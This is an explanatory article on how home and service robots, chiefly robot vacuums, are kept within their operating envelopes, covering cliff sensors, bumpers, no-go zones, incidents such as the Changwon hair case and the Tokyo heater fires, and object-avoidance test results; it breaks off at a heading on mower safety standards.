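# How Deployed Home and Service Robots Are Kept Within Their Limits

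## What an operating envelope is and how to read one from a product

Service robots do useful work for people away from the factory production line, such as cleaning a floor, cutting a lawn or carrying linen through a hospital. Each works acceptably only under certain conditions of place, time, surroundings, speed and people nearby. These conditions are its operating envelope, which exists even if nobody has written it down. Makers of home and service robots seldom describe it in one document. A patchwork of sensors, barriers, rules and warnings keeps the robots within their limits.

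The robots fall into several groups. Robot vacuums are low, usually round machines that clean household floors on their own, and many also mop. Robotic mowers cut grass inside a boundary that the owner sets. Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) carry goods through warehouses and factories, navigating by themselves. Hospital delivery robots are similar and carry medicines, meals and linen between departments. Sidewalk delivery robots, which US laws usually call personal delivery devices, bring food and parcels to customers at around walking pace. Some hotels and shops use robots to greet guests, carry luggage or clean. The newest group is general-purpose robots, often humanoid, which their makers intend for many tasks in places that nobody has prepared for them.

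### The limits of one robot vacuum

Narwal makes household robots that vacuum and mop. In its safety instructions, Narwal restricts the robot to flat indoor floors with no barrier higher than 15 mm in the cleaning area, and to temperatures between 0 and 35 °C. Owners must keep the robot out of direct sunlight and must not use it to pick up water or run it in an office, a shop, or a room with an unattended infant, child or pet. In the manual for one model, the Freo, Narwal also rules out long-pile carpets, open balconies and any area with a steep drop and no guardrail. On a separate question-and-answer page, Narwal asks owners to clean up pet waste by hand before they start the robot. On another page, Narwal warns that the robot's cliff sensors, which face downward and stop it at an edge, may miss stairs lower than 10 cm and very dark floors.

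An owner would have to open at least four documents to collect these conditions. Some pages cover several models, so the owner must also work out which figures apply to their own robot.

The documents do not always agree. One clause of the safety instructions bars the robot from any area with access to a downward stairway. A later clause explains how to run it in such an area, either by making sure that it can detect the step or by marking a no-go zone, an area on its stored map that it must not enter. The barrier height is 15 mm in the safety instructions, but a Narwal help page gives 2 cm as the height that most of its models can climb. The lower figure may be a cautious limit and the higher one a measure of ability, but an owner with an 18 mm door sill cannot tell which applies.

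The pages also imply a limit that is easy to miss unless they are read together. The robot can climb up to 2 cm, but its sensors may overlook a drop of less than 10 cm. It could therefore drive from a hall into a living room 6 cm lower and be unable to climb back.

The limits also differ between models. Narwal advertises a 4 cm climb for its newer Flow, but explains that this applies to double thresholds, which have two steps, and that the limit for a single threshold is 3 cm. Roborock, a rival maker, advertises that its Saros 20 can cross a double threshold of 4.5 plus 4.3 cm. "Flat floor" therefore means different things for different products. Temperature limits vary too. Roborock's *Safety Guidelines & Certification* gives a range of 4 to 40 °C for a machine that does much the same job. Roborock also forbids owners to run the robot where someone is lying on the floor.

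### The operational design domain

Developers of automated vehicles have a name and a format for the document that is missing here. SAE International, an engineering society, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed a particular driving system, or one feature of it. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats this definition and notes that the conditions can include environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD applies to one system in one configuration, so changing the sensors may also change the ODD.

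The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) groups the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, including the zone, the junctions, and the drivable area with its surface and edges. Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, and connectivity (the data links the vehicle relies on). Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, so a limit on the vehicle's speed belongs here.

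Most of these headings have a counterpart in the vacuum's documentation. The place is a private home, and the surface is a flat, dry floor. The only weather limit is a temperature range. The lighting limits exclude direct sunlight, and the cliff sensors don't work properly on very dark floors. For connectivity, Narwal lists a 2.4 GHz wireless network among its set-up requirements. Children and pets take the place of other road users.

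ISO says the boundaries of an operational design domain (ODD) should be objective and the whole definition testable, so that engineers can derive test scenarios inside it, outside it and on its edge. Engineers can't derive such scenarios from Narwal's instruction to "use extra care when cleaning near stairs", but they could from a measurable limit such as "no stairs lower than 10 cm".

ISO also distinguishes the ODD from two concepts that are easily confused with it. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where someone wants to use the system, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the system at a given moment. Before deployment, the developer should compare the ODD with the target domain. If the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as a maneuver that brings it to a low-risk state. For a robot vacuum,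 the target domain is a home that the maker never visits. Narwal asks owners to check that their home meets the set-up conditions.

An explicit boundary also gives the developer something to prove. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance for automated vehicles from a University of York safety program, requires developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A vacuum with working cliff sensors can detect the edge of a tall, pale staircase and reach a safe state. It usually can't detect that it is in an office or that the child in the room is alone.

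ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur in the real world, and its standard does not cover how a vehicle should monitor the conditions. Hawkins warns that very detailed descriptions can grow too large to handle, and suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports finding no established methods for modeling and documenting ODDs in a form that suits safety engineering. The institute has tried its own methods on autonomous mobile robots as well as cars, so the concept has begun to spread beyond road vehicles, although it is still unsettled even for them.

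### Declared and implicit envelopes

The maker states a declared envelope as a boundary, while an outsider has to infer an implicit one from the product and everything around it. The practical difference is clearest when a condition is left out. If a developer's written ODD omits snow, a regulator can require the developer to explain why before anyone drives in snow. If a vacuum's manual doesn't mention glass floors, the owner can't tell whether the maker tested them and found no trouble or never thought of them.

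Some products sit between the two, such as Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot with a camera on a mast and a small cargo bin. Amazon's *Safety & Compliance Information for Astro* excludes homes with steps between 3.5 and 10 cm tall, and homes with downward staircases whose edge is curved or has corners. It also excludes elevators and moving walkways, requires floors to comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act, the law that sets accessibility requirements for US buildings, and limits cargo to 4.4 pounds (2 kg). An engineer could test most of these limits. The excluded range of step heights looks like the result of real testing, since presumably the wheels can handle lower steps and the sensors can detect higher ones.

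Amazon sets many of Astro's limits but makes the user responsible for keeping it within its "intended use, and intended environments". The user is also responsible for alerting bystanders and teaching them how to behave safely around it. Amazon doesn't describe in that document what Astro does when it reaches one of the excluded steps.

### Where to look for an implicit envelope

The first place to look is the specification sheet, which gives the machine's physical limits. For the Neomow X, a robotic mower, Hookii lists a maximum slope of 24°, obstacles up to 5 cm high and passages at least 77 cm wide. These figures describe what the mower can manage and don't establish whether it is safe on a 24° slope with a dog on the lawn. Sensors add other limits. Tapo, TP-Link's smart-home brand, states that the cliff sensor on its vacuums does not work on black floors. Software settings can also change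 the limits. Narwal's app has a "Stairless Mode" in which the robot ignores drops, so a family member in a two-story house can turn off its protection against falling down the stairs with one tap.

Safety standards are a less obvious source but often a more revealing one, because laboratories need a physical object to test with. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for household appliances. Its amendment for robotic mowers, IEC (2020), deals with foot probes, which are artificial feet for the mechanical safety tests. The shape, size and stiffness of a probe show what kind of body the test was designed around. Passing the test gives some evidence about how a mower behaves around feet like the probe, but little about anything else that might lie in the grass. Scope clauses are less informative to an outsider. The new edition of the vacuum cleaner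 standard, IEC (2026), defines its scope by type of appliance and rated voltage, which determines what laboratories must test but not which floors are safe.

The law and the site add conditions that inspecting the hardware would not reveal. Fraunhofer IESE gives the example of an automated vehicle that carries goods inside a logistics warehouse, where the rules for machinery apply. If the operator wants the same vehicle to take goods along a public road to a nearby building, different rules apply, even though the vehicle hasn't changed. The operator also needs a different safety analysis, because the warehouse was part of what kept the vehicle safe.

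Another source is the manual, which sets out the intended use, meaning the use for which the maker supplies the product, as distinct from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary behavior. Manuals contain the most limits and need the most careful reading, because they mix real findings with boilerplate. Narwal tells owners not to leave the vacuum unattended while it is plugged in, which is an odd instruction for a machine that is kept on a charging station and probably came from ordinary appliances. A precise number is more likely to reflect something an engineer measured. SoftBank Robotics' *Handling the machine* says people should stay about 46 cm away from one of the company's commercial cleaning robots while it works, but passers-by have not read the manual and so may not know to keep that distance.

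### What holds the robot to a limit

Reading an operating envelope means identifying both the limits and what enforces them. The robot may enforce a limit itself, its surroundings may do so, or a person may have to. Stairs show all three. Narwal's cliff sensors stop the robot at the edge without human help. Roborock requires a secure physical barrier wherever its robot works in a raised area. Philips (2021) warns that the light in the room and the color of the floor can affect how well the drop sensors react, so it relies on owners to make up for this weakness by monitoring the robot carefully, particularly on its first runs and near a staircase.

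The three kinds of limit fail in different ways. Dust or a dark floor can blind a sensor, and Roborock warns that shoes or mats near stairs can make its sensors malfunction. A barrier fails if somebody moves it. A limit that depends on a person fails when that person is out, and people buy robot vacuums largely to run them while they are out.

Many arrangements combine these kinds. For a home with black floors, Tapo advises owners to block the stairs with an object, let the robot build its map, and then draw no-go zones around the places where it might fall. The object protects the robot during mapping. Afterwards the robot stays out of the zones by itself, but only if the owner drew them correctly and the map still matches the house. An emergency stop button is also a combination, since it is part of the machine but works only when a person presses it. The automatic equivalent is a protective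 stop, which a safety function triggers and after which the robot may resume.

The same division appears in professional practice. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes a risk table for a mobile robot that works near people, with a measure against each hazard. The measures include a lower speed to address the robot's strength and speed, a good layout plan for equipment lying on the ground, and training for an unqualified user. An employer can order all of these and check that they happen, but a household has no one in that position. This is a reason to trust person-enforced limits less at home than at work.

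A robot's light weight is a protection that needs no sensor, barrier or attentive owner. Kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving, is E = ½mv², where m is the mass in kilograms and v is the speed in meters per second. Narwal gives the weight of the Freo as about 4.35 kg, so at an assumed 0.3 m/s it carries roughly 0.2 joules, little more than a nudge. The robot loses this advantage if it falls from a height. If it drives off the edge of a loft 2.5 m up, it reaches the floor below with about 107 joules, more than five hundred times as much.

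## How floor sensors, bumpers and no-go zones confine a robot vacuum

A robot vacuum's low mass doesn't protect it in a fall, so makers rely on cliff sensors to keep it away from edges. In January 2001, iRobot, the US company behind the Roomba, applied for a patent on an inexpensive design. The patent, listed on Google Patents as *Robot obstacle detection system*, gives enough dimensions to work out what such a sensor can and can't detect.

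### How a cliff sensor works

Each sensor has an infrared emitter and a light detector, each in a narrow tube. The emitter's tube confines its light to a beam, and the detector's tube limits the directions from which light can reach it. The tubes lean toward each other, so the beam crosses the detector's field of view in a small region below the robot, at the height where the floor should be. If the floor is there, it reflects some of the light back to the detector. If the front of the robot is over a staircase, the beam lands lower down, outside the field of view, so the detector receives no signal and the robot starts an avoidance maneuver.

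In one version the tubes are 31.24 mm apart with an angle of 60° between them, so each leans 30° from the vertical. Their center lines meet (31.24 ÷ 2) ÷ tan 30°, or about 27 mm, below the tubes. The tubes sit 13.8 mm above the robot's underside, which rides half an inch (12.7 mm) above the floor. The tubes are therefore 26.5 mm above the floor, and the lines cross almost exactly at floor level.

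The beam and the field of view are cones, so they overlap for some distance above and below that point. The overlap ends 29 mm below the robot's underside, or about 16 mm below the floor. iRobot wanted the robot to climb or descend steps of up to 5/8 inch (15.9 mm), because door thresholds and rug edges can be that high. The sensor's range therefore matches the height of step the wheels can cross.

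With crossed beams, the result depends mostly on distance, and a very reflective floor delays the detection of a drop only slightly. A simpler sensor that pointed straight down and measured brightness might receive as much light from a pale floor far below as from a dark floor close by. iRobot also made the emitter flicker several thousand times a second and tuned the detector to that frequency, so that sunlight and fluorescent lamps would not register as reflections.

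### Black floors and shallow steps

The detector can't distinguish a missing floor from one that absorbs the light. iRobot set the threshold so that the darkest available flooring would still register at full overlap, but some carpets are evidently darker than that. *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?*, a November 2025 support page from the smart-home brand eufy, lists 20 models as unsuitable for black floors and dark carpets and describes the problem as common to all robot vacuums with infrared sensors. Patterned carpets can also cause the problem. In the post *Do not buy the TP-Link Tapo RV30 Max Plus*, an owner running 2026 firmware reported that a black and red carpet constantly set off false cliff errors and that the robot needed rescuing every time.

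Dirt can have a similar effect. Roborock's Q7 Max manual lists dirty cliff sensors as one reason a robot begins to miss certain spots. In all these cases the robot errs on the safe side, avoiding a floor that would have held it.

The sensor can also make the opposite error and miss a drop. When the floor is only slightly too low, the beam and the field of view still partly overlap and some light comes back. This does little harm in iRobot's design, because the robot can climb back up any step that shallow. Narwal's sensors may miss drops of less than 10 cm, about six times iRobot's limit of 16 mm. Narwal doesn't explain the figure, but climbing ability is probably part of the reason. With a 16 mm limit, a robot standing on a 2 cm door sill wouldn't drive back down. That would justify a limit somewhat above 2 cm, but hardly one of 10 cm.

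Narwal and Tapo also both warn that dark floors are a fall risk, which is puzzling because in the patent's design a black landing should stop the robot well short of the stairs. Neither company explains how a dark floor leads to a missed drop. Makers may lower the threshold so that their robots will run on dark carpets, and a faint reflection from a floor farther down could then count as solid ground.

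Tapo suggests that owners test the floor sensors by turning the robot upside down and pressing the start button. The main wheels should spin briefly and then stop as an alarm sounds, because working sensors facing a distant ceiling should detect a drop. This test doesn't establish whether the sensors would also detect a 5 cm step.

### Why owners disable the sensor

Many owners with dark rugs choose to do without cliff protection. The cheapest method is to cover the sensors with something reflective so that they always detect a floor. In Instructables' *Roomba Avoids Black Color Pattern on Rugs*, the owner of a Roomba Discovery puts masking tape over its four sensors. An owner in the forum thread *Option to turn off cliff sensors* reported that masking tape only produced an error on a Roborock S6 Pure. In *Wyze vacuum and black squares on carpet*, a Wyze owner found that plain white paper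 failed but paper covered with clear packing tape worked. Another Wyze owner reported, in *Robot vacuum unable to transition between surfaces (cliff sensor issue)*, that the reflective piece had to sit at an angle, slightly away from the sensor. This follows from the crossed-beam geometry, since a patch pressed flat against the sensor lies above the region where the beam and the field of view meet.

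Others have made more lasting changes. *How to Modify Cliff Sensors so they never signal a cliff* describes cutting out the baffles inside a Roomba's sensors so that light passes straight from the emitter to the detector. Its author, Lowe, warns that the change can't be undone, and reports that the robot then cleaned until its battery ran out, which it had not done in months. *Roomba Cliff Sensor Cap*, on Printables, presents a 3D-printed cover, whose designer also put a sticker on the robot as a reminder that the cliff sensor no longer works.

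These owners have a reasonable case. If someone has a black rug, the sensor's false alarms leave the rug dirty and the robot in need of rescue on every run. In return, the sensor prevents an occasional fall, and in a home without stairs it may never prevent one. *Vacuum cliff sensor bypass* makes this case for one-story homes. On Roborock's forum, an owner with three robots on three levels wrote that only one of them needed cliff sensors, and suggested that the company could ask customers to sign a waiver. In another thread there, *S6 Max V Question*, an owner argued in May 2020 that dark carpets are probably more common than stairs. That is a guess, but it points to the difficulty that Roborock has to choose a threshold for every home it sells to, while each owner knows what is in their own.

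The argument is sound for that home as it is now, but the robot stays modified when conditions change. A Roomba with its baffles cut out looks normal and is unlikely to carry a warning sticker, so its next owner may have stairs and not know about the change.

Turning off drop detection through an official setting is easier to reverse than cutting the sensor wires. Narwal says its Stairless Mode makes the robot better at climbing obstacles but disables drop detection. The company restricts the mode to homes with no stairs, balconies or open ledges. The setting applies to the whole robot, so it doesn't help an owner who has both a black rug and a staircase.

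In October 2024, SwitchBot offered a more selective workaround for its S10 while it looked for a permanent solution. Owners can mark dark carpets on the robot's map, and the robot then lowers the sensitivity of its cliff sensors. Near stairs, SwitchBot recommends a no-go zone instead. This workaround preserves more protection than tape does, but it makes the cliff sensors depend on the map. If the robot misjudges its position, the sensors may be least sensitive just when the no-go zone is in the wrong place.

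### Detection by contact

The bumper detects obstacles above floor level. It is usually a movable shell at the front that presses a switch when the robot runs into something. In the "random bounce" mode that iRobot describes, the robot drives in a straight line until it touches an obstacle, turns away in a random direction and repeats. It can move around a room this way without a map.

A Q7 Max can detect obstacles by bumping into them because it weighs about 3.7 kg and moves slowly, so the bump is only a nudge. A car that relied on contact would detect a pedestrian only after hitting them. A bumper also has an advantage over an infrared sensor, because a black chair leg presses the switch as well as a white one. iRobot's robots follow walls with the same kind of crossed-beam sensor turned sideways. If that sensor misses a very dark wall, the robot touches the wall and turns away, which does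 much less harm than driving off a stair.

Contact sensing works badly for objects that break, tip over or give way before the switch closes. Roborock asks owners to pick up vases and plastic bags before cleaning starts. The Q7 Max has a second, vertical bumper, presumably to detect furniture too low for the laser turret on top of the robot to fit under.

Bumpers remain in use on robot vacuums, although newer robots avoid many obstacles without touching them. Roborock still fits one to the Saros 10R, a high-end 2025 model. TechRadar's *How do robot vacuums navigate?* associates bump sensors with some budget models, but it also reports that vacuums that navigate by camera tend to bump into furniture.

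### Boundaries that owners place or draw

Cliff sensors and bumpers will not keep a robot away from a dog's water bowl. The older solution is to place a boundary marker on the floor. This can be an infrared virtual wall, a small beacon whose beam the robot treats as a barrier, or a magnetic strip, which needs no battery. eufy advises owners of compatible models to lay boundary strips around dark flooring, which stops the robot from getting stuck there but leaves the area uncleaned.

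Makers have since moved many of these boundaries into software. GearBrain, a technology site, describes an update that let owners of several iRobot models draw "Keep Out Zones" on a map of the home instead of using the company's Lighthouse beacons. Because these zones have no physical markers, the robot estimates its own position, compares it with the zone's coordinates, and turns back when it is about to enter.

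A no-go zone is therefore only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position and heading. According to TechRadar, most high-end robots navigate by lidar, which measures distances with a laser, while others use a camera to recognize visual landmarks. Mirrors can reflect the laser and distort the robot's sense of location, although the reviewer, who owns many mirrors, has never had that problem. Camera navigation gets worse in dim light and in rooms with few distinctive features. An error in the heading estimate shifts distant zones more than near ones. If the estimate is off by 5°, a zone 6 m away shifts by 6 × tan 5°, or about half a meter, which could leave the top stair outside the zone.

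Roborock warns that moving the S4 Max by hand, or changing the home significantly, may erase its no-go zones and invisible walls. The Q7 Max builds a new map after its position changes significantly. If it detects that it is inside a no-go zone, it reports an error and the owner has to move it out.

Makers disagree about what the zones are for. Roborock tells S4 Max owners to use them only to customize the cleaning area, never to isolate hazards. iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?* suggests using them for pet bowls, clutter and places where the robot keeps getting stuck, where a failure would usually be no worse than a nuisance. Tapo's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall* recommends a virtual wall to keep the robot away from dangerous places such as stairs. Narwal tells owners to draw a no-go zone at stairs that its cliff sensors may miss, where a line on a map could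 be all that prevents a fall. Roborock's warning better fits how the zones work. A zone near stairs is still worth drawing, but only as a backup to a cliff sensor that works there or to a solid barrier.

One way to rank these boundaries is by how well they work after someone carries the robot upstairs and starts it there. The bumper and cliff sensors still work, with the same weaknesses as before, because they depend only on contact and reflected light. The beacons and strips don't need the robot to know where it is, but someone has to put them in the right place, and they are still downstairs. The no-go zones rank last because they need a saved map of the right floor and the robot's correct position on it. A solid gate at the top of the stairs also has to be put in place, but it is much stronger than a strip because it stops the robot even if every sensor fails.

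### Depth sensors and stair climbers

Recent models have better navigation sensors. The *Roborock Saros 10R Robot Vacuum Review*, from the testing site RTINGS, notes that Roborock removed the laser turret so that the robot fits under lower furniture. Roborock replaced it with a time-of-flight sensor, which it advertises as having 21,600 points. This type of sensor measures distances in many directions by timing how long light takes to return, while a basic cliff sensor detects only whether there is a drop. A camera helps the robot recognize objects.

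The safeguards near stairs have changed much less. In the manual for the same model, Roborock lists cliff sensors on the underside, warns that they are less effective on dark carpets, and keeps its usual rule that raised areas need a physical barrier. The depth sensor seems to have improved navigation without removing the need for a barrier.

Cliff detection is harder on a robot that can climb higher thresholds. RTINGS reports in its *Roborock Qrevo Curv Robot Vacuum Review* that this model adjusts the height of its individual wheels and clears thresholds of up to 4 cm. To get back down from a threshold that high, it must drive off a step two and a half times as deep as iRobot's design allowed.

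Robot vacuums may soon be able to climb stairs. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Roborock showed the Saros Rover, which has two jointed legs with a wheel at the end of each. According to Galaxus' *This robot hoover has legs and can even climb stairs*, the robot climbs by extending its legs to lift its body, setting the body down on the next step and pulling the legs up after it. Vacuums from eufy and Dreame instead ride over the stairs on a second robot. Gizmodo's *Roborock’s Next Stair-Climbing Robot Vacuum Has Actual Legs* reports that the Rover is also meant to clean each step. Roborock told Gizmodo that it is a real product in development with no confirmed launch date. In the company's demonstration, the Rover climbed stairs, jumped and slid down a ramp, according to BGR's *Roborock's Latest Robot Vacuums Do More Than Climb Stairs*.

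A stair-climbing vacuum can't turn away from every drop. It has to distinguish a stair it can descend from the open side of a landing, so it needs to know how deep the drop is and what lies at the bottom. Stairs also wouldn't keep it on the ground floor, as they do with vacuums that can't climb, so a family that wanted it to stay there would have to shut a door or rely on a no-go zone.

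## Pet waste, cords, hair and sleeping people in front of robot vacuums

A robot vacuum can do damage even when it stays on the right floor and inside its boundaries. In August 2016, Jesse Newton wrote on Facebook that his Roomba had spread his new puppy's waste around the house. The puppy had left it on the floor overnight, and the robot began its scheduled run at 1:30 a.m., while the family slept. iRobot replied that it saw such incidents often.

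Nothing in the robot had broken. The cliff sensors detected a floor, and the mess was too soft to press the bumper. The brushes and wheels picked it up, and the robot kept covering as much of the floor as it could reach, as iRobot had designed it to do. This thorough coverage made the damage worse. At an assumed 0.3 m/s, a vacuum travels more than a kilometer in an hour.

Makers such as Narwal ask owners to remove pet waste before a run, but when the vacuum starts on a schedule, nothing prompts the owner to look at the floor first. Owners are unlikely to give up scheduling. In *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, an account of RTINGS's test methods, Lanctot says that running at night or during working hours is arguably the whole point of a robot vacuum.

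### Asleep on the floor in Changwon

In early 2015 a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, fell asleep on the floor at home and woke in pain because her robot vacuum had sucked in her hair. According to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015), she looked for the power switch, couldn't stop the machine and called emergency services. Firefighters freed her, and she lost some hair but wasn't seriously injured.

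Reports differ on the date of the accident and on who responded. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), which carries the Daily Telegraph's text, gives the date as January 3 and mentions two paramedics. CBS News reports four firefighters and prints a fire station photograph dated February 3, while the product-testing site Reviewed gives February 5. February 3 is the most likely date, because the photograph came from the rescuers and CBS News placed the accident in the week before its report.

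Accounts also differ on whether she knew the robot was running. CBS News reports that she set it to work and lay down, whereas The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015) reports that she had forgotten it was due to run. The brand is unknown. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first called it a Roomba, then added a statement from iRobot that it was not one of its models. Crowe also reports that the robot ran for more than a minute after catching her hair.

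The robot's low mass did not protect her, because the pull came from the motor that turns the brush rather than from the robot's movement. A bumper might have touched her head, but hair spread over the floor lies below the bumper and doesn't press a switch. Hair is also one of the main things people buy these machines to pick up, and the robot could not tell loose hair from hair still attached to someone.

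The design was based on the assumption that people do not lie on floors. CBS News explains that in a typical South Korean home, middle-aged and elderly people often prefer to rest on the floor, and that Western mattresses and bed frames became widely available only in the 1990s. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner* mentions Japan as another country where napping on the floor is common. Roborock's present rule against running the robot where someone is lying on the floor has almost no effect on a household with beds and sofas, but in a home where people sleep on the floor, it rules out cleaning at night and during naps.

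### Two fires in Tokyo

A robot vacuum can also cause harm by moving a dangerous object, such as an electric heater. The Tokyo Fire Department's *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！* (2019), a public warning about electric heaters and robot vacuums, describes two apartment fires. In December 2018 a resident heard the fire alarm from downstairs, returned to the living room and found an electric heater burning against the sofa. The heater had been 50 cm from the sofa, and the robot had been running. In February 2019 a fire burned 20 m² of another apartment while the resident was out. A heater under a desk had moved, and the robot was on a timer. Nobody was hurt in either fire.

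The department then put a heater on a wooden floor with a robot from the same maker. The robot pushed the heater along and sometimes turned it, so objects beside or behind the heater could also catch fire. It also caught the power cord and dragged the heater by it. A bumper makes a robot turn away only if the obstacle resists, and a light heater slides. The department advises owners to unplug electric heaters before an automatic run, but this again depends on someone remembering to do it.

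These cases are anecdotes. They show that a robot vacuum can trap hair or start a fire, and how, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require counts of injuries and of robots in use. The Irish Times put sales of the Roomba alone at well over 10 million by early 2015, so the attention given to one woman's hair getting caught suggests that serious injuries were uncommon. This evidence is weak, because a person who pulls free after losing a few strands has little reason to report it.

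### Recognizing objects one class at a time

iRobot's remedy for pet waste was the Roomba j7+, which it launched in September 2021 at a starting price of $849. The robot carries a camera, and its software tries to identify common obstacles, including cords and pet waste, before the robot reaches them. According to The Robot Report, a robotics news site, it sends a photo of each hazard to the owner's phone. The owner can tell it to avoid the object or clean around it, and how to treat similar ones in future.

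A robot with a basic proximity sensor detects that something is ahead but treats every obstacle alike. If it can also classify objects, it can apply a different rule to each class. Lanctot gives the example of pet waste, which needs plenty of clearance, and shoes, which need much less. If the robot kept as far from shoes as from waste, it would leave large areas uncleaned.

The operating envelope therefore grows one class of object at a time. Roombas before the j7+ needed a floor free of pet waste. The j7+ could also work on a floor with pet waste, as long as its camera recognized the waste. Anything the software could not identify stayed outside the envelope unless another sensor detected it. iRobot planned to add more classes through software updates, so the envelope could grow after the sale.

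Makers now advertise long lists of objects their vacuums can recognize. The Saros 10R can recognize up to 108 items, according to Gizmodo, and the testing site Vacuum Wars lists 280 for Dreame's X60 Max Ultra Complete. These counts are a poor guide to how reliably a vacuum handles objects within each class. Gizmodo's reviewer found that the Saros 10R was very good at avoiding cables in general but always sucked up the same two in the office, an Ethernet cable and an HDMI cable.

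Obstacle detection can also be too sensitive. RTINGS's *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) reports that this model treated larger pieces of debris on carpet as obstacles, so the testers had to switch off obstacle avoidance to measure how well it cleaned. The robot also classed dining chairs as furniture likely to trap it and cleaned around the outside of the table. An owner who turns off avoidance to clean under the table also loses its protection against cords and pet waste.

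### iRobot's promise to pet owners

iRobot backed the j7+ with an unusual guarantee, the Pet Owner Official Promise, or P.O.O.P. In iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*, the company undertakes to replace the robot free of charge if it encounters pet waste and fails to avoid it. The small print limits the offer to one year from purchase, to solid waste from a cat or dog, and to a replacement robot.

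These limits help show the robot's operating envelope, which excludes vomit, rabbit droppings and liquid waste, although a puppy with an upset stomach is one of the likelier causes of a mess at 1:30 a.m. The time limit is harder to justify on technical grounds, since a camera that recognizes waste in the first year should still do so in the second. It probably serves to cap the company's costs.

A replacement robot leaves most of the loss with the owner, who still has to clean the rugs or pay someone else to do it. The Robot Report described the j7+ as "guaranteed to detect and maneuver around" a puppy's mess, which overstates the offer, because iRobot guaranteed only compensation if the robot failed. Even so, the company put money behind a specific claim, which a warning in a manual does not do. The amount was modest. If one robot in a hundred led to a claim, replacements at the full launch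 price would cost about $8.50 per robot sold.

### How well recognition works

RTINGS has tested the j7+ against the Roomba i7, an iRobot model without object recognition. Its testers lay carpet over half a room and place household objects in the same positions every time. The bare floor has a pair of shoes, a sock, a loosely coiled extension cord, a steel pet bowl and a small pile of fake pet waste. The carpet has shoes, a sock, a USB cord with its charger and a second pile of fake waste. The robot cleans the room three times while the testers record which objects it avoids and when they have to intervene. Even brief contact with the waste counts as an intervention.

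*iRobot Roomba i7 vs Roomba j7+* gives these results:

| | Roomba i7 | Roomba j7+ |
|---|---|---|
| Objects avoided, bare floor | 0% | 93% |
| Objects avoided, carpet | 0% | 58% |
| Interventions, bare floor | 20% | 0% |
| Interventions, carpet | 25% | 0% |
| Always avoided pet waste | No | Yes |

RTINGS has described the scoring in two ways. Lanctot writes that the worst of the three runs sets the score, while Jakab writes in *Test Bench 1.0* that testers combine all three. The percentages fit Jakab's version. One run past five objects cannot produce 93%, but 14 out of 15 rounds to 93%, and 7 out of 12 rounds to 58%.

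The i7 avoided nothing, so it must have hit the pet waste on every run. Those collisions account for all of its interventions, since the waste was one of five objects on the bare floor and one of four on the carpet. It apparently ran into the cords without needing an intervention. The j7+ avoided the waste every time, but on the carpet it hit something else in five of the nine remaining encounters. Lanctot notes that upright carpet fibers can make a flat sock harder to detect.

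The camera clearly helped, but the pet-waste result comes from only six encounters, two in each run. If encounters are independent, a robot that misses one pile in ten would still have about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of avoiding all six. In a home where a puppy has an accident every week and the robot always reaches it before anyone cleans it up, that robot would drive through about five piles a year. The test also used only solid fake waste, the same narrow category that iRobot's promise covers.

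### Robots tested in 2026

Both Roombas are old models, but the j7+ still compares well with newer robots. RTINGS's *Robot Vacuum Reviews List* gives it 8.4 out of 10 for obstacle handling, a broader score that also reflects how well a robot handles furniture. Seven models tested in January and February 2026 score between 3.9 and 8.7. The robot with 8.7 scores only 3.0 for picking up debris from hard floors, so a robot that handles obstacles well may still clean poorly.

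The best recent models consistently avoid pet waste in the RTINGS test. *Roborock Saros 20 vs Dreame X60 Max Ultra Complete*, updated in August 2026, reports that the Dreame does, and *Dreame Aqua10 Ultra Roller vs Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai* reports that the Dyson does. Dreame's Aqua10 did not, so a buyer can't rely on the brand. In updates to its *MOVA P50 Pro Ultra Robot Vacuum Review* between August and October 2026, RTINGS recommended the newly tested eufy Omni S2, MOVA V50 Ultra Complete and MOVA MOBIUS 60 for better obstacle avoidance. The Omni S2 also leads Vacuum Wars' obstacle avoidance ranking, which uses different tests.

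Roborock's 2026 flagship, the Saros 20, is worse at avoiding pet waste than its predecessor, the Saros 10R. The 10R avoids it consistently, while the Saros 20 does not and often needs help on carpet. RTINGS says the two share the same hardware and attributes the difference to software. Software updates can let a robot handle new kinds of objects, so they could presumably also make it worse at handling familiar ones, and the owner would see no change in the machine.

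Even the Saros 10R still has trouble with cords. It was the first robot to get a perfect score in all five of Vacuum Wars' obstacle tests, one of which uses power cords and charging cables. Yet RTINGS's *Roborock Saros 10R Robot Vacuum Review* found that it often fails to identify USB cords and can get tangled in them. The robot has a more cautious setting, but it may miss large areas of floor when using it.

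The RTINGS course contains no heater, no long hair and no person lying down, so a high score doesn't show that a robot would have avoided the woman in Changwon. To do that, the robot would have to recognize the person and keep farther away than the length of their hair. It couldn't just treat hair as an obstacle, because it has to pick hair up.

A schedule tied to the owner's absence avoids that problem without the robot having to recognize anything. The j7+ can start cleaning when the owner's phone leaves a set area around the home and stop when the phone returns. This protects an owner who naps on the floor, as long as the phone is home too, but not a relative who stays behind. The robot also runs when the owner isn't there to notice a puppy's mess or a heater sliding toward the sofa. The second Tokyo fire started in an empty apartment, and a neighbor noticed the smoke.

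## What the mower safety standard requires, and the animals its tests leave out

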